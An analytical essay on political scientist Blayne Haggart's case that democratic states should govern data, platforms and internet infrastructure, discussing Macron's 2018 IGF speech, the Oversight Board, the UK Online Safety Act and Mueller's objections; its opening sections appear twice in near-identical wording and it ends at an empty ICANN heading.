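# Blayne Haggart's case for state-led digital sovereignty

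## Blayne Haggart and the dispute over who governs the internet

Blayne Haggart is a political scientist at Brock University in St. Catharines, Canada, who studies how control over knowledge turns into economic and political power, with a focus on intellectual property, data and the rules of the internet. He chairs Brock's political science department and is a senior fellow of the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank in Waterloo, Ontario. CIGI's managing director introduced him as its newest fellow in the Canada School of Public Service's *The New Economy Series* (2020). Before his doctorate he worked as an economist in the research service of Canada's Parliament and as a reporter and editor, according to his faculty page, Brock University's *Blayne Haggart*. Much of his work is collaborative, including *The New Knowledge* (2023), written with Natasha Tusikov,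 a criminologist at York University in Toronto, and *Power and Authority in Internet Governance* (2021), edited with Tusikov and Jan Aart Scholte of Leiden University.

Haggart holds that democratic states should have the final say over data, digital infrastructure and platforms, meaning services such as Facebook or TikTok that carry what their users post and set the rules for it. His reason, given in Brock News' *Brock expert examines role of states in internet governance* (2021), is that if governments are "not going to regulate, someone else is going to do it." Many people who work on internet policy worry more that national laws will break the worldwide network into national pieces, a "splinternet". Haggart thinks this worry wrongly assumes that the present internet is neutral ground, when decisions by American multinationals have shaped much of it. He and his co-editors are more reserved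 in the introduction to the 2021 book, where they ask under what conditions a larger role for government would be good or bad.

### How the internet grew with governments on the sidelines

The internet began as a United States government project between the late 1960s and the early 1990s. It spread around the world in the following decades, while governments, as Haggart and colleagues describe them, were mostly spectators. Until the 1990s, nearly all global policy came from multilateral bodies such as the United Nations, where states are the only members and make rules by agreement. The internet expanded just as a different format, multistakeholder governance, was coming into use. In this format, firms, engineers, academics and activists make the rules together, sometimes with governments, and states have no special authority.

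Three sets of organisations run the internet's core this way. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) oversees domain names, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes the technical standards that let machines exchange data, and five regional registries hand out the numerical addresses. Governments can advise ICANN but have no formal status at the IETF or the registries.

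A political belief that governments should stay out of the internet developed alongside these arrangements. John Perry Barlow, co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, set it out in his 1996 "Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace". Barlow listed France, Germany, Italy and the United States as would-be tyrants alongside China, Russia and Singapore. Haggart's case depends on distinguishing democracies from dictatorships, which Barlow did not do.

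Supporters of the multistakeholder format say it is more expert, more flexible and more open to participation than government by treaty. Critics answer that participation is very unequal, and that big corporations and powerful countries get most of what they want. They add that the United States government sponsored both ICANN and the IETF in their early years, so the supposed absence of the state was always partly the absence of states other than the US. Some of these critics would hand the work to the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency in which governments decide. Haggart shares much of the criticism, but he does not want dictatorships to have the same say as democracies, so a body open to every state on equal terms does not fit his programme well.

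### Four things a state might govern

"Governing the internet" can mean several quite different activities, and Haggart and colleagues separate four.

- *Physical infrastructure* is the cables, exchange points and connected devices. A state that controls these can switch the network off, as India did for many months in the Muslim-majority region of Kashmir.
- *Virtual infrastructure* is the names, numbers and protocols that ICANN, the IETF and the registries look after. An example is the domain name system, which turns the name a person types into the numerical address of a machine.
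- *Data* here means information about users and what they do online. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation limits what companies may do with it. Police may want the same information to catch a criminal, or a government to follow its opponents.
- *Content* is the text, images and sound that pass through the network, and laws against hate speech are the familiar case.

The editors remark that a person could reach different conclusions about each of the four, and the case for national control does look stronger for some than for others. Machines must follow the same protocol to connect, but countries with different libel laws can still exchange email. An argument based on the differences between societies therefore has most force for content and data, and less for addresses and protocols. A shutdown is the crudest of these tools because it cuts off everything at once. Elected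 governments, including India's, also use it.

In the Brock News interview, Haggart drew on a chapter by Niels ten Oever, a media scholar at the University of Amsterdam, who finds that the engineering bodies put interconnection above other goals. States also have to consider social stability and economic performance, and Haggart accepts that acting on those concerns may mean limiting interconnection.

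### Macron at the Internet Governance Forum

The dispute came into the open in Paris on 12 November 2018, when French president Emmanuel Macron told roughly 1,000 participants at the Internet Governance Forum that the internet needed much more regulation (Ermert, 2018, *IGF Needs Bold Reform, Internet Needs More Regulation, Says President Macron*). The forum is an annual UN meeting where governments, companies and civil society discuss the internet but make no decisions. By Haggart and colleagues' count, no head of government had addressed it in thirteen years, and politicians who did appear usually thanked the participants for their important work.

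The official text of the speech, *IGF 2018 Speech by French President Emmanuel Macron* (Macron, 2018), describes two models that he wanted to avoid. In the "Californian" internet, dominant private companies are in charge. Macron praised their achievements but said that nobody had elected them and that handing them his decisions was not his contract with France's citizens. In the "Chinese" internet, the state has a place, but a "hegemonic" one, and it treats individual freedom differently from France. Macron proposed a third path, in which democratic governments regulate with companies and civil society. When he heard what he called "disapproving murmurs" at the word "regulate", he replied that the audience's mistrust was unfair because "Not all governments are equal". He argued that if elected governments do not set the law on their citizens' data, companies will in effect set it through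 their economic dominance, and people will have accepted that as the more legitimate arrangement.

He proposed requiring platforms to achieve results against terrorist material and child sexual abuse images. Hate speech and libel, whose legal limits vary by country, would need other measures and often a judge. French regulators would spend part of 2019 working with Facebook's staff on proposals against hateful content. The Forum would start producing recommendations and answer directly to the UN Secretary-General.

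Haggart was in the audience when Macron asked a multistakeholder gathering to rethink its premises. In *Global platform governance and the internet-governance impossibility theorem*, Haggart (2019) writes that the speech was controversial there partly because Macron started from the preservation of democracy, while the audience was used to starting from free speech and net neutrality, the principle that networks should treat all traffic alike.

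According to the Internet Governance Project (2018), a research group based at the Georgia Institute of Technology, some participants in the hall were glad that a president had taken the Forum seriously, while others were outraged. The group itself warned that governments might become the main decision-makers and that the Forum's conclusions might become binding. Techdirt criticized the speech in an article titled *In A Speech Any Autocrat Would Love*. Replying to a critical post by Fattal (2018) on the site CircleID, one reader, John Curran, called the remarks "incredibly important" as a clear statement of how governments saw the situation.

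The Internet Governance Project also raised an objection to Macron that applies to Haggart. It argued that France's being a democracy does not settle the matter, because democracies befriend undemocratic governments and trade away their values when it suits them. The objection is fair, and allowing only democracies to regulate would not answer it, because it concerns how democracies behave.

Macron may not have been proposing what his critics feared. He called for "a new multilateralism", which sounds like rule by states, but described it as cooperation among states and all the other groups present. Ermert understood him to be recommending the multistakeholder development of rules, while the Internet Governance Project saw the speech as a threat to that approach. The text supports both readings. Haggart prefers Macron's framework to three rival proposals but calls it more of a sketch than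 a worked-out plan. The speech also gave him and Tusikov the idea for the 2021 book, which grew out of a workshop they held with Scholte in Germany the July after the speech.

### The steps of Haggart's argument

Haggart starts from the claim that someone always sets the rules, which he takes from Susan Strange, a founder of international political economy. Strange distinguished the power to make another party do something from structural power, the ability to set the framework within which everyone else has to operate. She used the distinction in the debates of the 1980s and 1990s about American decline. Washington seemed less able to get its way directly, but American regulators and companies still defined the markets in which others had to compete. She located structural power in four areas: security, production, finance and knowledge. Haggart places the internet under knowledge. A company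 that decides what more than two billion people may post has structural power even if it never gives an order to a government.

On this account, no digital market is unregulated. Haggart and Tusikov give the example of internet-connected goods. The buyer owns the object, but the seller keeps control of its software and the data it produces because contract and intellectual property law allow this. Platforms are similarly free to moderate as they like because Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act shields them from liability for most of what their users post and most of what they remove. When a government declines to regulate, it leaves in place rules that legislatures and courts have already made, largely to the companies' advantage. This seems to me the strongest part of the case, since a person can accept it and still oppose every proposed regulation.

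## Blayne Haggart and the dispute over who governs the internet

Blayne Haggart is a political scientist at Brock University in St. Catharines, Canada, where he chairs the political science department. He studies how control over knowledge turns into economic and political power, with a focus on intellectual property, data and the rules of the internet. He is also a senior fellow of the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank in Waterloo, Ontario. CIGI's managing director introduced him as its newest senior fellow in the Canada School of Public Service's *The New Economy Series* (2020). Before his doctorate, he worked as an economist in the research service of Canada's Parliament and as a reporter and editor, according to his Brock faculty page, *Blayne Haggart*. He does much of his work with others. He wrote *The New Knowledge* (2023) with Natasha Tusikov, a criminologist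 at York University in Toronto, and they edited *Power and Authority in Internet Governance* (2021) with Jan Aart Scholte of Leiden University.

Haggart holds that democratic states should have the final say over data, digital infrastructure and platforms (services such as Facebook or TikTok that carry users' posts and set the rules for them), because someone will write the rules whether or not governments do. As he said of governments in Brock News' *Brock expert examines role of states in internet governance* (2021), "if they're not going to regulate, someone else is going to do it." Many people who work on internet policy worry more that national laws will split the worldwide network into a "splinternet" of national pieces. Haggart himself thinks they mistake the present internet for neutral ground, when decisions by American multinationals have shaped much of it. He and his co-editors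 are more reserved in the introduction to the 2021 book, where they ask under what conditions a larger role for government would be good or bad.

### How the internet grew with governments on the sidelines

The internet began largely as a United States government project between the late 1960s and the early 1990s. It spread around the world in the following decades, while governments, as Haggart and colleagues describe them, were mostly spectators. Until the 1990s, nearly all global policy came from multilateral bodies such as the United Nations, in which only states are members and they make rules by agreeing with one another. The internet expanded just as multistakeholder governance was coming into use. Under this format, firms, engineers, academics and activists make the rules together, sometimes with governments and sometimes without them, and states have no special authority.

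Three sets of organisations run the internet's core this way. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) oversees domain names, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes the technical standards that let machines exchange data, and regional registries hand out numerical addresses. Governments can advise ICANN but have no formal status at the IETF or the registries.

A political creed developed alongside these arrangements. In 1996 John Perry Barlow, co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, published a "Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace" in which he told governments to keep out. He listed France, Germany, Italy and the United States as offenders alongside China, Russia and Singapore. Haggart's case depends on distinguishing democracies from dictatorships, which Barlow did not do.

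Supporters of the multistakeholder format say it is more expert, flexible and open to participation than government by treaty. Critics answer that participation is very unequal, and that big corporations and powerful countries get most of what they want. They add that the United States government sponsored both ICANN and the IETF in their early years, so keeping states out has always partly meant keeping out states other than the US. Some of these critics would give the work to the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency in which governments decide. Haggart shares much of the criticism, but he does not want dictatorships to have the same rights as democracies, so a body open to every state on equal terms fits his programme poorly.

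### Four things a state might govern

"Governing the internet" can mean several quite different activities, and Haggart and colleagues separate four.

- *Physical infrastructure* is the cables, exchange points and connected devices. A state that controls these can switch the network off, as India did for many months in the Muslim-majority region of Kashmir.
- *Virtual infrastructure* is the names, numbers and protocols that ICANN, the IETF and the registries look after. An example is the domain name system, which turns the name a person types into the numerical address of a machine.
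- *Data* here means information about users and what they do online. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation limits what companies may do with it. Police may want the same information to catch a criminal, or a government to follow its opponents.
- *Content* is the text, images and sound that pass through the network, and laws against hate speech are the familiar case.

The editors remark that a person could reach different conclusions about each of the four, and the case for national control does look stronger for some than for others. Two countries can exchange email despite having different libel laws, but their machines cannot connect unless they follow the same protocol. An argument based on the differences between societies is therefore strongest for content and data, and weaker for addresses and protocols. A shutdown is the crudest of these tools because it cuts off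 everything at once, and elected governments use it too, as India has.

Haggart would resist too clean a separation. In the Brock News interview, he drew on a chapter by Niels ten Oever, a media scholar at the University of Amsterdam, who finds that people on the engineering side of internet governance value interconnection above other goals. States must also consider social stability and economic performance, and Haggart accepts that acting on those concerns may mean limiting interconnection.

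### Macron at the Internet Governance Forum

The dispute came into the open in Paris on 12 November 2018, when Emmanuel Macron, the president of France, told roughly 1,000 participants at the Internet Governance Forum that the internet needed much more regulation. Ermert (2018) reported the speech the same day in *IGF Needs Bold Reform, Internet Needs More Regulation, Says President Macron*. The forum is an annual UN meeting where governments, companies and civil society discuss the internet but do not make decisions. According to Haggart and colleagues, no head of government had addressed it in the previous thirteen years, and politicians who did appear usually complimented the participants on their important work.

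Macron (2018), in *IGF 2018 Speech by French President Emmanuel Macron*, described two models that he wanted to avoid. Dominant private companies run the "Californian" internet. Macron praised their achievements but said that nobody had elected them and that handing them all his decisions was not his contract with France's citizens. In the "Chinese" internet, the state has a "hegemonic" place and treats individual freedom differently from France. Macron proposed a third path, in which democratic governments regulate together with companies and civil society. When he heard what he called "disapproving murmurs" at the word "regulate", he replied that the mistrust was in a way unfair, because "Not all governments are equal". He argued that if elected governments do not set the law on their citizens' data, people will in effect have accepted that economic dominance gives companies a better right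 to do so.

He wanted to require platforms to achieve results against terrorist material and child sexual abuse images. Hate speech and libel, whose legal limits vary by country, would need other instruments and often a judge. French regulators would spend part of 2019 working with Facebook's staff on proposals against hateful content. He also wanted the Forum to start producing recommendations and to come directly under the UN Secretary-General.

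Haggart attended the speech. In *Global platform governance and the internet-governance impossibility theorem* (Haggart, 2019), he writes that it was controversial there partly because Macron started from preserving democracy, while the audience was used to starting from free speech and net neutrality, the principle that networks should treat all traffic alike.

The Internet Governance Project (2018), a research group at the Georgia Institute of Technology, reported mixed reactions. Some participants were glad that a president had taken the Forum seriously, while others were outraged. The group itself warned that governments might become the main decision-makers and that the Forum's conclusions might become binding. Techdirt was harsher, with the headline *In A Speech Any Autocrat Would Love*. John Curran replied to a critical post by Fattal (2018) on the site CircleID, calling the president's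 remarks "incredibly important" as a clear statement of how governments saw the situation.

The Internet Governance Project also raised an objection to Macron that applies to Haggart. It argued that France's being a democracy does not settle the matter, because democracies befriend undemocratic governments and trade away their values when it suits them. Allowing only democracies to regulate would not answer this objection, because it concerns how democracies behave.

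Macron may not have been proposing what his critics feared. He called for "a new multilateralism", which sounds like rule by states, but described it as cooperation among states and all the other groups present. Ermert understood him to be recommending the multistakeholder development of rules, while the Internet Governance Project saw a threat to it. The text supports both readings. Haggart prefers Macron's framework to three rival proposals but calls it more of a sketch than a finished plan. The speech also gave the three editors the idea for the 2021 book, which grew out of a workshop they held in Germany the following July.

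### The steps of Haggart's argument

Haggart starts from the claim that someone always sets the rules, which he takes from Susan Strange, a founder of international political economy. Strange distinguished the power to make another party do something from what she called structural power, the ability to set the framework in which everyone else has to operate. She used the distinction in the debates of the 1980s and 1990s about American decline. The US government seemed less able to get its way directly, but American regulators and companies still defined the markets in which others had to compete. She located structural power in four areas: security, production, finance and knowledge. Haggart places the internet under knowledge. A company that decides what more than two billion people may post has structural power even if it never gives an order to a government.

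On this account, no digital market is unregulated. Haggart and Tusikov give the example of internet-connected goods. The buyer owns the object, but the seller often keeps control of its software and the data it produces, because contract and intellectual property law allow this. Platforms' freedom to moderate as they like also comes from law. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act shields them from liability for most of what users post and most of what the platforms remove. A government that declines to regulate therefore leaves in place rules that legislatures and courts have already made. This is the strongest part of the case, though a person can accept it and still oppose every proposed regulation.

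Strange's theory gives no reason to prefer the state as the holder of this power. Haggart and Germain (2025) stress in *Strangely inspired* that she never saw power as the state's alone, and that who holds it in a given case has to be investigated. They also discuss a difficulty that Benjamin Cohen, a scholar of international money, found in her framework. Cohen argues that authority over finance has spread across so many actors and informal norms that nobody leads. If the same were true of parts of the internet, plausibly its protocols, the question "who decides?" would have no clear answer there. It does have a clear answer for Facebook, which Mark Zuckerberg controls.

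Haggart also argues that societies legitimately disagree about what the rules should be. Different countries view Holocaust denial differently. Many Americans treat the First Amendment as the standard for everyone, while other people, including some Americans, think the prevailing reading of it is extreme. For Haggart, the issue is always "what limitations, and in whose favour". In *Don't Fear the Splinternet*, Haggart makes the same point about banking, where Canada's cautious rules and the looser American ones reflect different values and neither set is objectively right. People within the same country also disagree. In *Implementing a National Data Strategy*, Tusikov and Haggart (2018) argue that competing interests make public consultation a necessary part of writing such a strategy, and they offer Brazil's consultation on its Internet Bill of Rights as a model.

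Haggart first asks who makes the rules and to whom they answer, because if no set of rules is objectively best, rules should be judged by how people arrive at them. In his view, only states and companies make the rules, while users put pressure on them from outside as voters and customers. Facebook's users cannot remove Zuckerberg the way voters can remove a government, so a hate-speech rule that an elected parliament passes has a claim to obedience that the same rule in a company's terms of service lacks. Haggart builds on this to argue that democracy, national sovereignty and uniform global platform rules cannot all fully coexist.

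The argument from disagreement to *national* democracy has a gap, because a national majority can overrule a minority much as a global platform overrules a country. The minority has votes and usually courts, which is more than a platform's users have, but people in Kashmir had both and still lost internet access. Haggart concedes, following the criminologist John Braithwaite, that democracies can dominate people too, and says a full assessment would have to examine how democratic each state's own procedures are.

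Haggart defined sovereignty in a January 2026 article for The Conversation about Microsoft's promise to invest in Canada. He wrote that it is essentially control, meaning a state's ability to govern what happens inside its borders and what crosses them. Digital sovereignty is a state's ability to control the data, software and infrastructure on which its society depends. He grants that sovereignty is never absolute, since no state is fully self-sufficient and countries benefit from expertise and resources they lack at home. This concession makes his position more workable but also harder to test, because a government can always claim that its partial control is enough. Haggart's remedy is to spend less time on the word and ask who controls the software and data.

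## Four proposals for governing online speech

Haggart argues that democracy, national sovereignty and uniform platform rules cannot all fully coexist, adapting an argument the economist Dani Rodrik made about trade and finance. Rodrik holds that the world can have at most two of three things: democracy, national self-determination and hyperglobalization, meaning a world economy in which national rules are not allowed to impede cross-border exchange. If countries keep hyperglobalization and national self-determination, they give up democracy, because governments must fit their laws to the needs of international business whatever voters want. If they keep hyperglobalization and democracy, they give up national self-determination, because voters would have to form a single worldwide electorate. If they keep democracy and national self-determination, they give up hyperglobalization and must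 accept that goods and money will face different rules at different borders.

Haggart applied this trilemma to the internet in 2019. Online, hyperglobalization means one set of rules for every country, often enforced by a platform, while content and data cross borders freely. Like Rodrik, he thinks worldwide democracy is unrealistic, because it would need a global political community with shared norms and a way to hold its rulers accountable. He also doubts that informed consumers could replace voters, because outside certifiers have their own agendas and people cannot easily judge a complicated service or leave a monopoly. That leaves platforms and states, so he asks which of them would make the rules under each proposal.

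### Facebook's Oversight Board

Facebook proposed a board of forty outside experts to hear appeals against its decisions on particular posts. Haggart classed this as hyperglobalization without democracy, because Facebook would still write one set of rules for everyone and would help choose the first members. The board could hear only a tiny share of disputes, and he thought it foolish to expect forty people to account for the differences between all the societies they would judge.

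Haggart also wrote that the Board could only issue recommendations, but its rulings on individual posts are binding. Facebook's *Oversight Board Charter* (2019) commits the company to carry them out unless doing so could break the law. The company announcement that Haggart cites on this point, *Establishing Structure and Governance for an Independent Oversight Board* (Harris, 2019), also calls them binding. But the charter makes the Board's policy guidance advisory, and the Board judges posts by Facebook's own policies and values. Haggart's larger point, that Facebook keeps the power to write the rules, therefore still holds.

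The Oversight Board was still operating in late 2026. In its five-year report, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Board says that Meta, Facebook's parent company, has honoured its rulings and, by the Board's own count, implemented 75% of its more than 300 recommendations. Meta was free to refuse the rest. No other platform had followed Meta's example. According to Social Media Today, which drew on reports by Reuters and Platformer, Meta considered dropping the Board before giving it $13 million to continue through at least 2028.

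In October 2026, the Oversight Board (2026) criticised Meta for wrongly acting against a "No Kings" protest account in the United States and against the advertising accounts of Brazil's president. It added that Meta still does not publish measures of how well its election enforcement works, which the Board had requested after Brazil's 2022 election. In another case, *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, the Board overruled Meta and decided that a deepfake of a British local politician should be removed as hate speech against refugees. Many people would welcome that decision, but British voters did not choose the people who made it.

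### A human-rights standard, a national regulator and Macron's plan

David Kaye, an American legal scholar who was then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, wanted governments and companies to follow international human rights law. In his 2019 book *Speech Police*, he used Article 19 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which protects free expression, as the benchmark. Haggart objects that someone has to interpret the article, and thinks Kaye mostly leaves this to the platforms. Kaye proposes that they consult councils of civil society groups and appoint "desk officers" for each country, ideally its own nationals. Neither the councils nor the officers could overrule the platforms. The desk officers also remind Haggart of colonial administration. Kaye worries that "ill-intentioned governments" might capture the councils. Haggart asks who decides which governments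 those are, and would instead look at whether a policy was made democratically.

Haggart's criticism is a little hard on Kaye. By Haggart's account, Kaye thinks political communities should write the rules for public speech and wants independent courts or agencies to handle takedowns, so platforms would not make the final decision on every post. But Kaye also tells governments to avoid heavy-handed content regulation, and he does not resolve how a political community can write the rules while its government holds back.

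The British government's Online Harms White Paper, from April 2019, proposed an independent regulator to enforce a "duty of care" that companies would owe their users. The regulator would write codes of practice, demand annual transparency reports and oversee complaints procedures. It would also have powers over harmful but legal material, such as disinformation and trolling, and critics expected this to chill lawful speech. Haggart answers that democracies routinely delegate rule-making. Central banks set interest rates independently of politicians, who might otherwise misuse the power, and he thinks speech rules may need similar independence. He cares most about whether people can appeal the policies and change them.

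Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023, with the communications regulator Ofcom as enforcer. Ministers had already dropped the most disputed part of the plan, the duties concerning material that was legal but harmful to adults. Opponents defeated those duties through ordinary politics, and Facebook's users have no equivalent way to remove a rule.

Haggart is concerned that the White Paper says little about the rest of the world. If every country copied the British approach, each would be a separate jurisdiction, and cross-border communication would probably suffer. He prefers Macron's plan because it combines regulation by democratic states with an agreement among them on basic standards. The comparison somewhat favors Macron, because he had given a speech, which offered far less to criticize than Facebook's published charter or Britain's detailed policy paper.

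### Interoperable national rules

Haggart develops Macron's outline using "embedded liberalism", the political scientist John Ruggie's name for the economic order that followed the Second World War. Under it, capitalist democracies opened trade with one another but kept the power to intervene at home when flows of goods or capital threatened to destabilise their societies. Haggart wants the same arrangement for platforms. He uses "interoperability" to mean that national rules would differ, with a few shared "traffic rules" to manage the places where they meet.

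Countries could protect their own arrangements but not impose them on others. Haggart applies this to the European Union, and describes its ambition to be a "regulatory superpower" as neo-colonial. Following Rodrik, he would deny non-democracies the same rights and privileges as democracies, because he considers their decision-making illegitimate. He also suggests, more tentatively, that governments might break up the platforms by country. Facebook Canada would then be independent of Facebook Europe and answer to Canadian law.

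Haggart's example of Holocaust denial shows how the possible arrangements differ, though he does not work through it himself. Suppose a user in Texas posts that the Holocaust never happened, and people in Germany can read the post. German law makes Holocaust denial a crime, while the First Amendment generally prevents American governments from punishing it.

Under a single global rule, the platform makes one choice for both Germany and the United States. Facebook's worldwide rules allowed Holocaust denial until October 2020, when the company banned it. The ban brought Facebook's rule closer to German law, but neither Germans nor Americans had voted on it, and the company could reverse it. The Oversight Board could order Facebook to remove or restore a particular post but could not rewrite the rule.

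If each country applies its own law, German authorities can demand the post's removal but American authorities cannot. If Germany insisted that the platform remove it worldwide, Texans would in effect live under German speech law. The platform could avoid this by running closed German and American services, but then Germans would also lose access to the Texan's holiday photographs and everything else that Americans post.

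Interoperable rules would let the two countries keep their own laws and still share a network. The platform would hide the post from readers in Germany, leave it up in the United States and show the user's other posts in both countries. An agreement might apply the law of the reader's country, bar both governments from ordering worldwide removal and let the user appeal to a German court. These terms are only an illustration, since Haggart does not draft any. A German reader could still get around the block with software that disguises a computer's location.

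The case is harder when a third government asks the platform to hide a post that mocks its president. The technical step is the same as for Germany. Haggart's scheme treats the requests differently only if the third government is not a democracy, so it depends heavily on how countries are classified.

### Three kinds of legitimacy

The 2019 paper relied mainly on the question of who decides. *Democratic legitimacy in global platform governance* (2021), which Haggart wrote with Clara Iglesias Keller of the WZB Berlin Social Science Center, made this question one part of a fuller test. The test uses a framework that Fritz Scharpf and Vivien Schmidt had developed for judging the European Union.

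- *Input legitimacy* depends on whether the people affected can take part in setting the rules, and whether those in charge respond to them.
- *Throughput legitimacy* concerns the process. It should be effective, accountable, transparent and open to outside groups.
- *Output legitimacy* depends on whether the results improve people's lives and fit their values.

Strength in one kind of legitimacy does not always make up for weakness in another. Strong input legitimacy can compensate for weak output legitimacy, as when people accept a decision they dislike because their own parliament made it. People expect a process to be well run, so running it well adds little legitimacy, though running it badly can discredit good rules. A platform should therefore gain little legitimacy by carefully explaining its unpopular decisions.

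Haggart and Iglesias Keller kept three of the 2019 cases and replaced Macron's plan with adjudication by courts. Their model was the Manila Principles, civil society guidelines under which the law should not require a platform to restrict content unless a judge orders it. The detailed assessments below come from their 2020 conference draft.

| Case | Input | Throughput | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
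| Oversight Board | Weak: a company created it and still writes the rules | Its best claim: published reasons and a right of appeal | Doubtful: few cases, slow decisions, company values |
| Courts | Fairly strong in a democracy, but judges end up making policy | Good due process, but slow and limited to the parties' evidence | Binding and certain, but sometimes disproportionate |
| Kaye's standard | Weak: platforms interpret the law | Strong emphasis on transparency, less on accountability | Doubtful: societies read the same rights differently |
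| UK White Paper | Strong: an elected government and Parliament | Promising design | Unknown |

They fear that courts can turn a private dispute into national policy, as happened in Brazil. A television personality and her boyfriend brought a privacy suit against YouTube over an unauthorised video. Copies kept reappearing after a judge ordered its removal, so the judge told internet providers to block YouTube throughout the country. The block lasted 48 hours.

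Facebook's consultation on its plans for the Board drew 650 people to workshops and 1,206 answers to a questionnaire, which the draft contrasts with the company's 2.5 billion users. The British government's consultation received 2,439 responses, also a very small share of the people affected, so the comparison is weaker evidence than it first appears. Britain's advantage in input legitimacy comes from its elections.

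The published article's highlights list democratic deficits on all three dimensions for every case except the British one. This is harsher than the draft, which calls input the courts' strongest claim. The British White Paper avoided a deficit on input because Parliament would create the regulator and could alter its powers, and on throughput because the design included transparency reports and a complaints system. It had no record on output to criticise, and the draft acknowledges that the White Paper's results could not be known. The draft also acknowledges that a notable number of individual respondents rejected the whole approach.

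The favourable British verdict also faces a more general difficulty. Moss (2025), in *Digital Regulation and Questions of Legitimacy*, argues that the qualities thought to make digital regulators effective, including technical expertise and cooperation with industry, widen the gap between them and democratic control. If so, Ofcom could lose input legitimacy as it becomes more effective. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* goes further, arguing that general calls for "more legitimate" content moderation are too vague and may encourage poor outcomes. The three-part test is more specific than those calls, but it gives no way to weigh a rule's popularity against its bad effects.

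### How far the trilemma holds

Haggart calls his trilemma an "impossibility theorem", but he argues for it by analogy with economics rather than deriving it from axioms. He claims only that nobody can have all three goods "simultaneously and in full", so a proposal can still achieve much of each, and his own remedy depends on this. The conflict also arises only where societies disagree. Governments almost everywhere ban child sexual abuse images, so a uniform rule against them barely limits democratic choice. I would use the trilemma to identify what a proposal gives up, not to prove that it must fail.

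Haggart concedes that democracies can dominate people. He adds that legal but harmful material probably hurts marginalised groups most, so regulating it might increase their freedom. This is plausible under a sympathetic government, but a hostile majority could use the same powers to silence those groups, which Kaye's standard is meant to guard against. Haggart replies that either a platform or a state must ultimately interpret human rights. This overlooks the European Court of Human Rights, which is neither and can rule against elected governments on speech. He could count the court as cooperation among democracies, since it depends on states to comply, but it still shows that democracies can accept an outside interpreter.

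Haggart's scheme also needs someone to decide which states are democratic. Macron put "illiberal democracies" between liberal democracies and dictatorships, and Haggart does not say which privileges such countries would have. If the United States and the European Union drew up the list, smaller democracies would face the great-power dominance he complains about. If governments classified themselves, nearly all would qualify as democratic.

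### Fragmentation and the banking comparison

Milton Mueller, a founder of the Internet Governance Project, objects to any government, elected or not, pursuing sovereignty online. In a keynote for a Leiden University programme on cyber norms, Mueller (2020) first defined fragmentation narrowly. The internet consists of tens of thousands of independently managed networks, which can exchange data because they all use the Internet Protocol. Engineers place this protocol at layer 3 of the standard model of network functions. On Mueller's definition, the internet fragments only if the world divides between incompatible protocols at that layer, and he saw no sign of this in 2020. Neither a German ban on Holocaust denial nor the blocking of a website would fragment the internet in this sense.

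Mueller still thinks states are doing damage. He calls their attempt to make authority over networks match national borders "alignment", and he argues that it cannot succeed. He defines sovereignty as supreme and exclusive authority, but connected networks form a shared space that no state fully controls. A state that insists on sovereignty must therefore either cut its connections and rule an isolated network, or compete to rule the whole network, which only one state can win. Cutting connections would do too much harm to any major economy, and competing for control would leave every country but the winner worse off. Mueller calls this dilemma the jurisdictional paradox.

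Haggart's best example is the European Union's data protection regulation, which binds companies wherever they are. Most multinational American companies chose to comply and several countries outside the Union passed similar laws, so the regional rule became nearly global. He sees the opposite effect in the American campaign against Chinese technology firms, which pushed China to develop its own chips and operating systems.

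The paradox is a convincing objection to absolute sovereignty, but Haggart does not argue for absolute sovereignty. Germany can have one post hidden without isolating itself or imposing its rules on Texas. Mueller himself grants that states can regulate platforms to some extent. The data protection example is more troublesome for Haggart, because a large market's rules can spread when companies find it easier to follow them everywhere. His principle that countries should not impose their rules on others includes no mechanism to stop this.

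Mueller also warns that governments strengthen the big platforms by relying on them to police speech, and that mandatory upload filters would wrongly block many posts. Splitting Facebook by country might reduce its power, but the resulting Canadian and European companies could still use the same faulty filters.

In *Don't Fear the Splinternet* (2023), Haggart responds to a broader fear that the internet will fragment. His example is the legal scholar Mark Lemley, who worries that European regulation will divide the American experience of the internet from the European one. Haggart answers that a single experience implies a single set of norms, and that banking works without one. A few financial centres and global firms dominate banking, yet countries regulate banks differently and money still crosses borders.

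Haggart adds that having different rules in different countries can limit how far a disaster spreads. Canada's conservative financial system helped it withstand the 2008 crisis, which began in the United States. Writing just after Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, he argued that the damage would have been far worse if the bank had served startups everywhere under American rules. He thinks platforms already pose this kind of risk, since one erratic owner can cause chaos for billions of people.

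Banking shows that a global industry can work under differing national laws. It is weaker evidence that differing laws contain the damage, because the 2008 crisis spread to many countries outside the United States. Cross-border banking also depends on decades of negotiation among central bankers and supervisors, who all want banks to stay solvent. Germany and the United States have no such shared aim on Holocaust denial, so an agreement between them could settle little more than whose law applies to which readers.

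## What ICANN, TikTok, Russia and the European Union show about state power

In *Power and Authority in Internet Governance*, Haggart, Tusikov and Scholte ask how far states are enlarging their role and when a larger role is good or bad. The ten chapters are detailed studies of institutions and countries. Four take the internet as a whole, three cover China and Russia, and three cover the European Union, Latin America and Brazil's "smart cities". The editors deliberately favoured contributors from outside the American mainstream of the field. The detailed studies are good at showing where governments run into problems, but they began as workshop papers, so they cannot show how common each problem is.

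The editors' conclusion is more guarded than Haggart's own essays. When the book came out, Haggart advised in Brock University's *Brock expert available to comment on role of states in internet governance* (2021) against fearing the splinternet, and his later essay on banking repeats this advice. The three editors write that private regulation might broadly suffice if the only aim is to keep networks connected, but that the democratic state "arguably has vital contributions to make" once the aims include human rights or consumer protection. They also find that democracies and dictatorships are more alike than expected in their dealings with technology companies. Haggart's programme gives the two kinds of state different rights, so it needs a clearer distinction between them than the book provides.

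### How ICANN left American supervision

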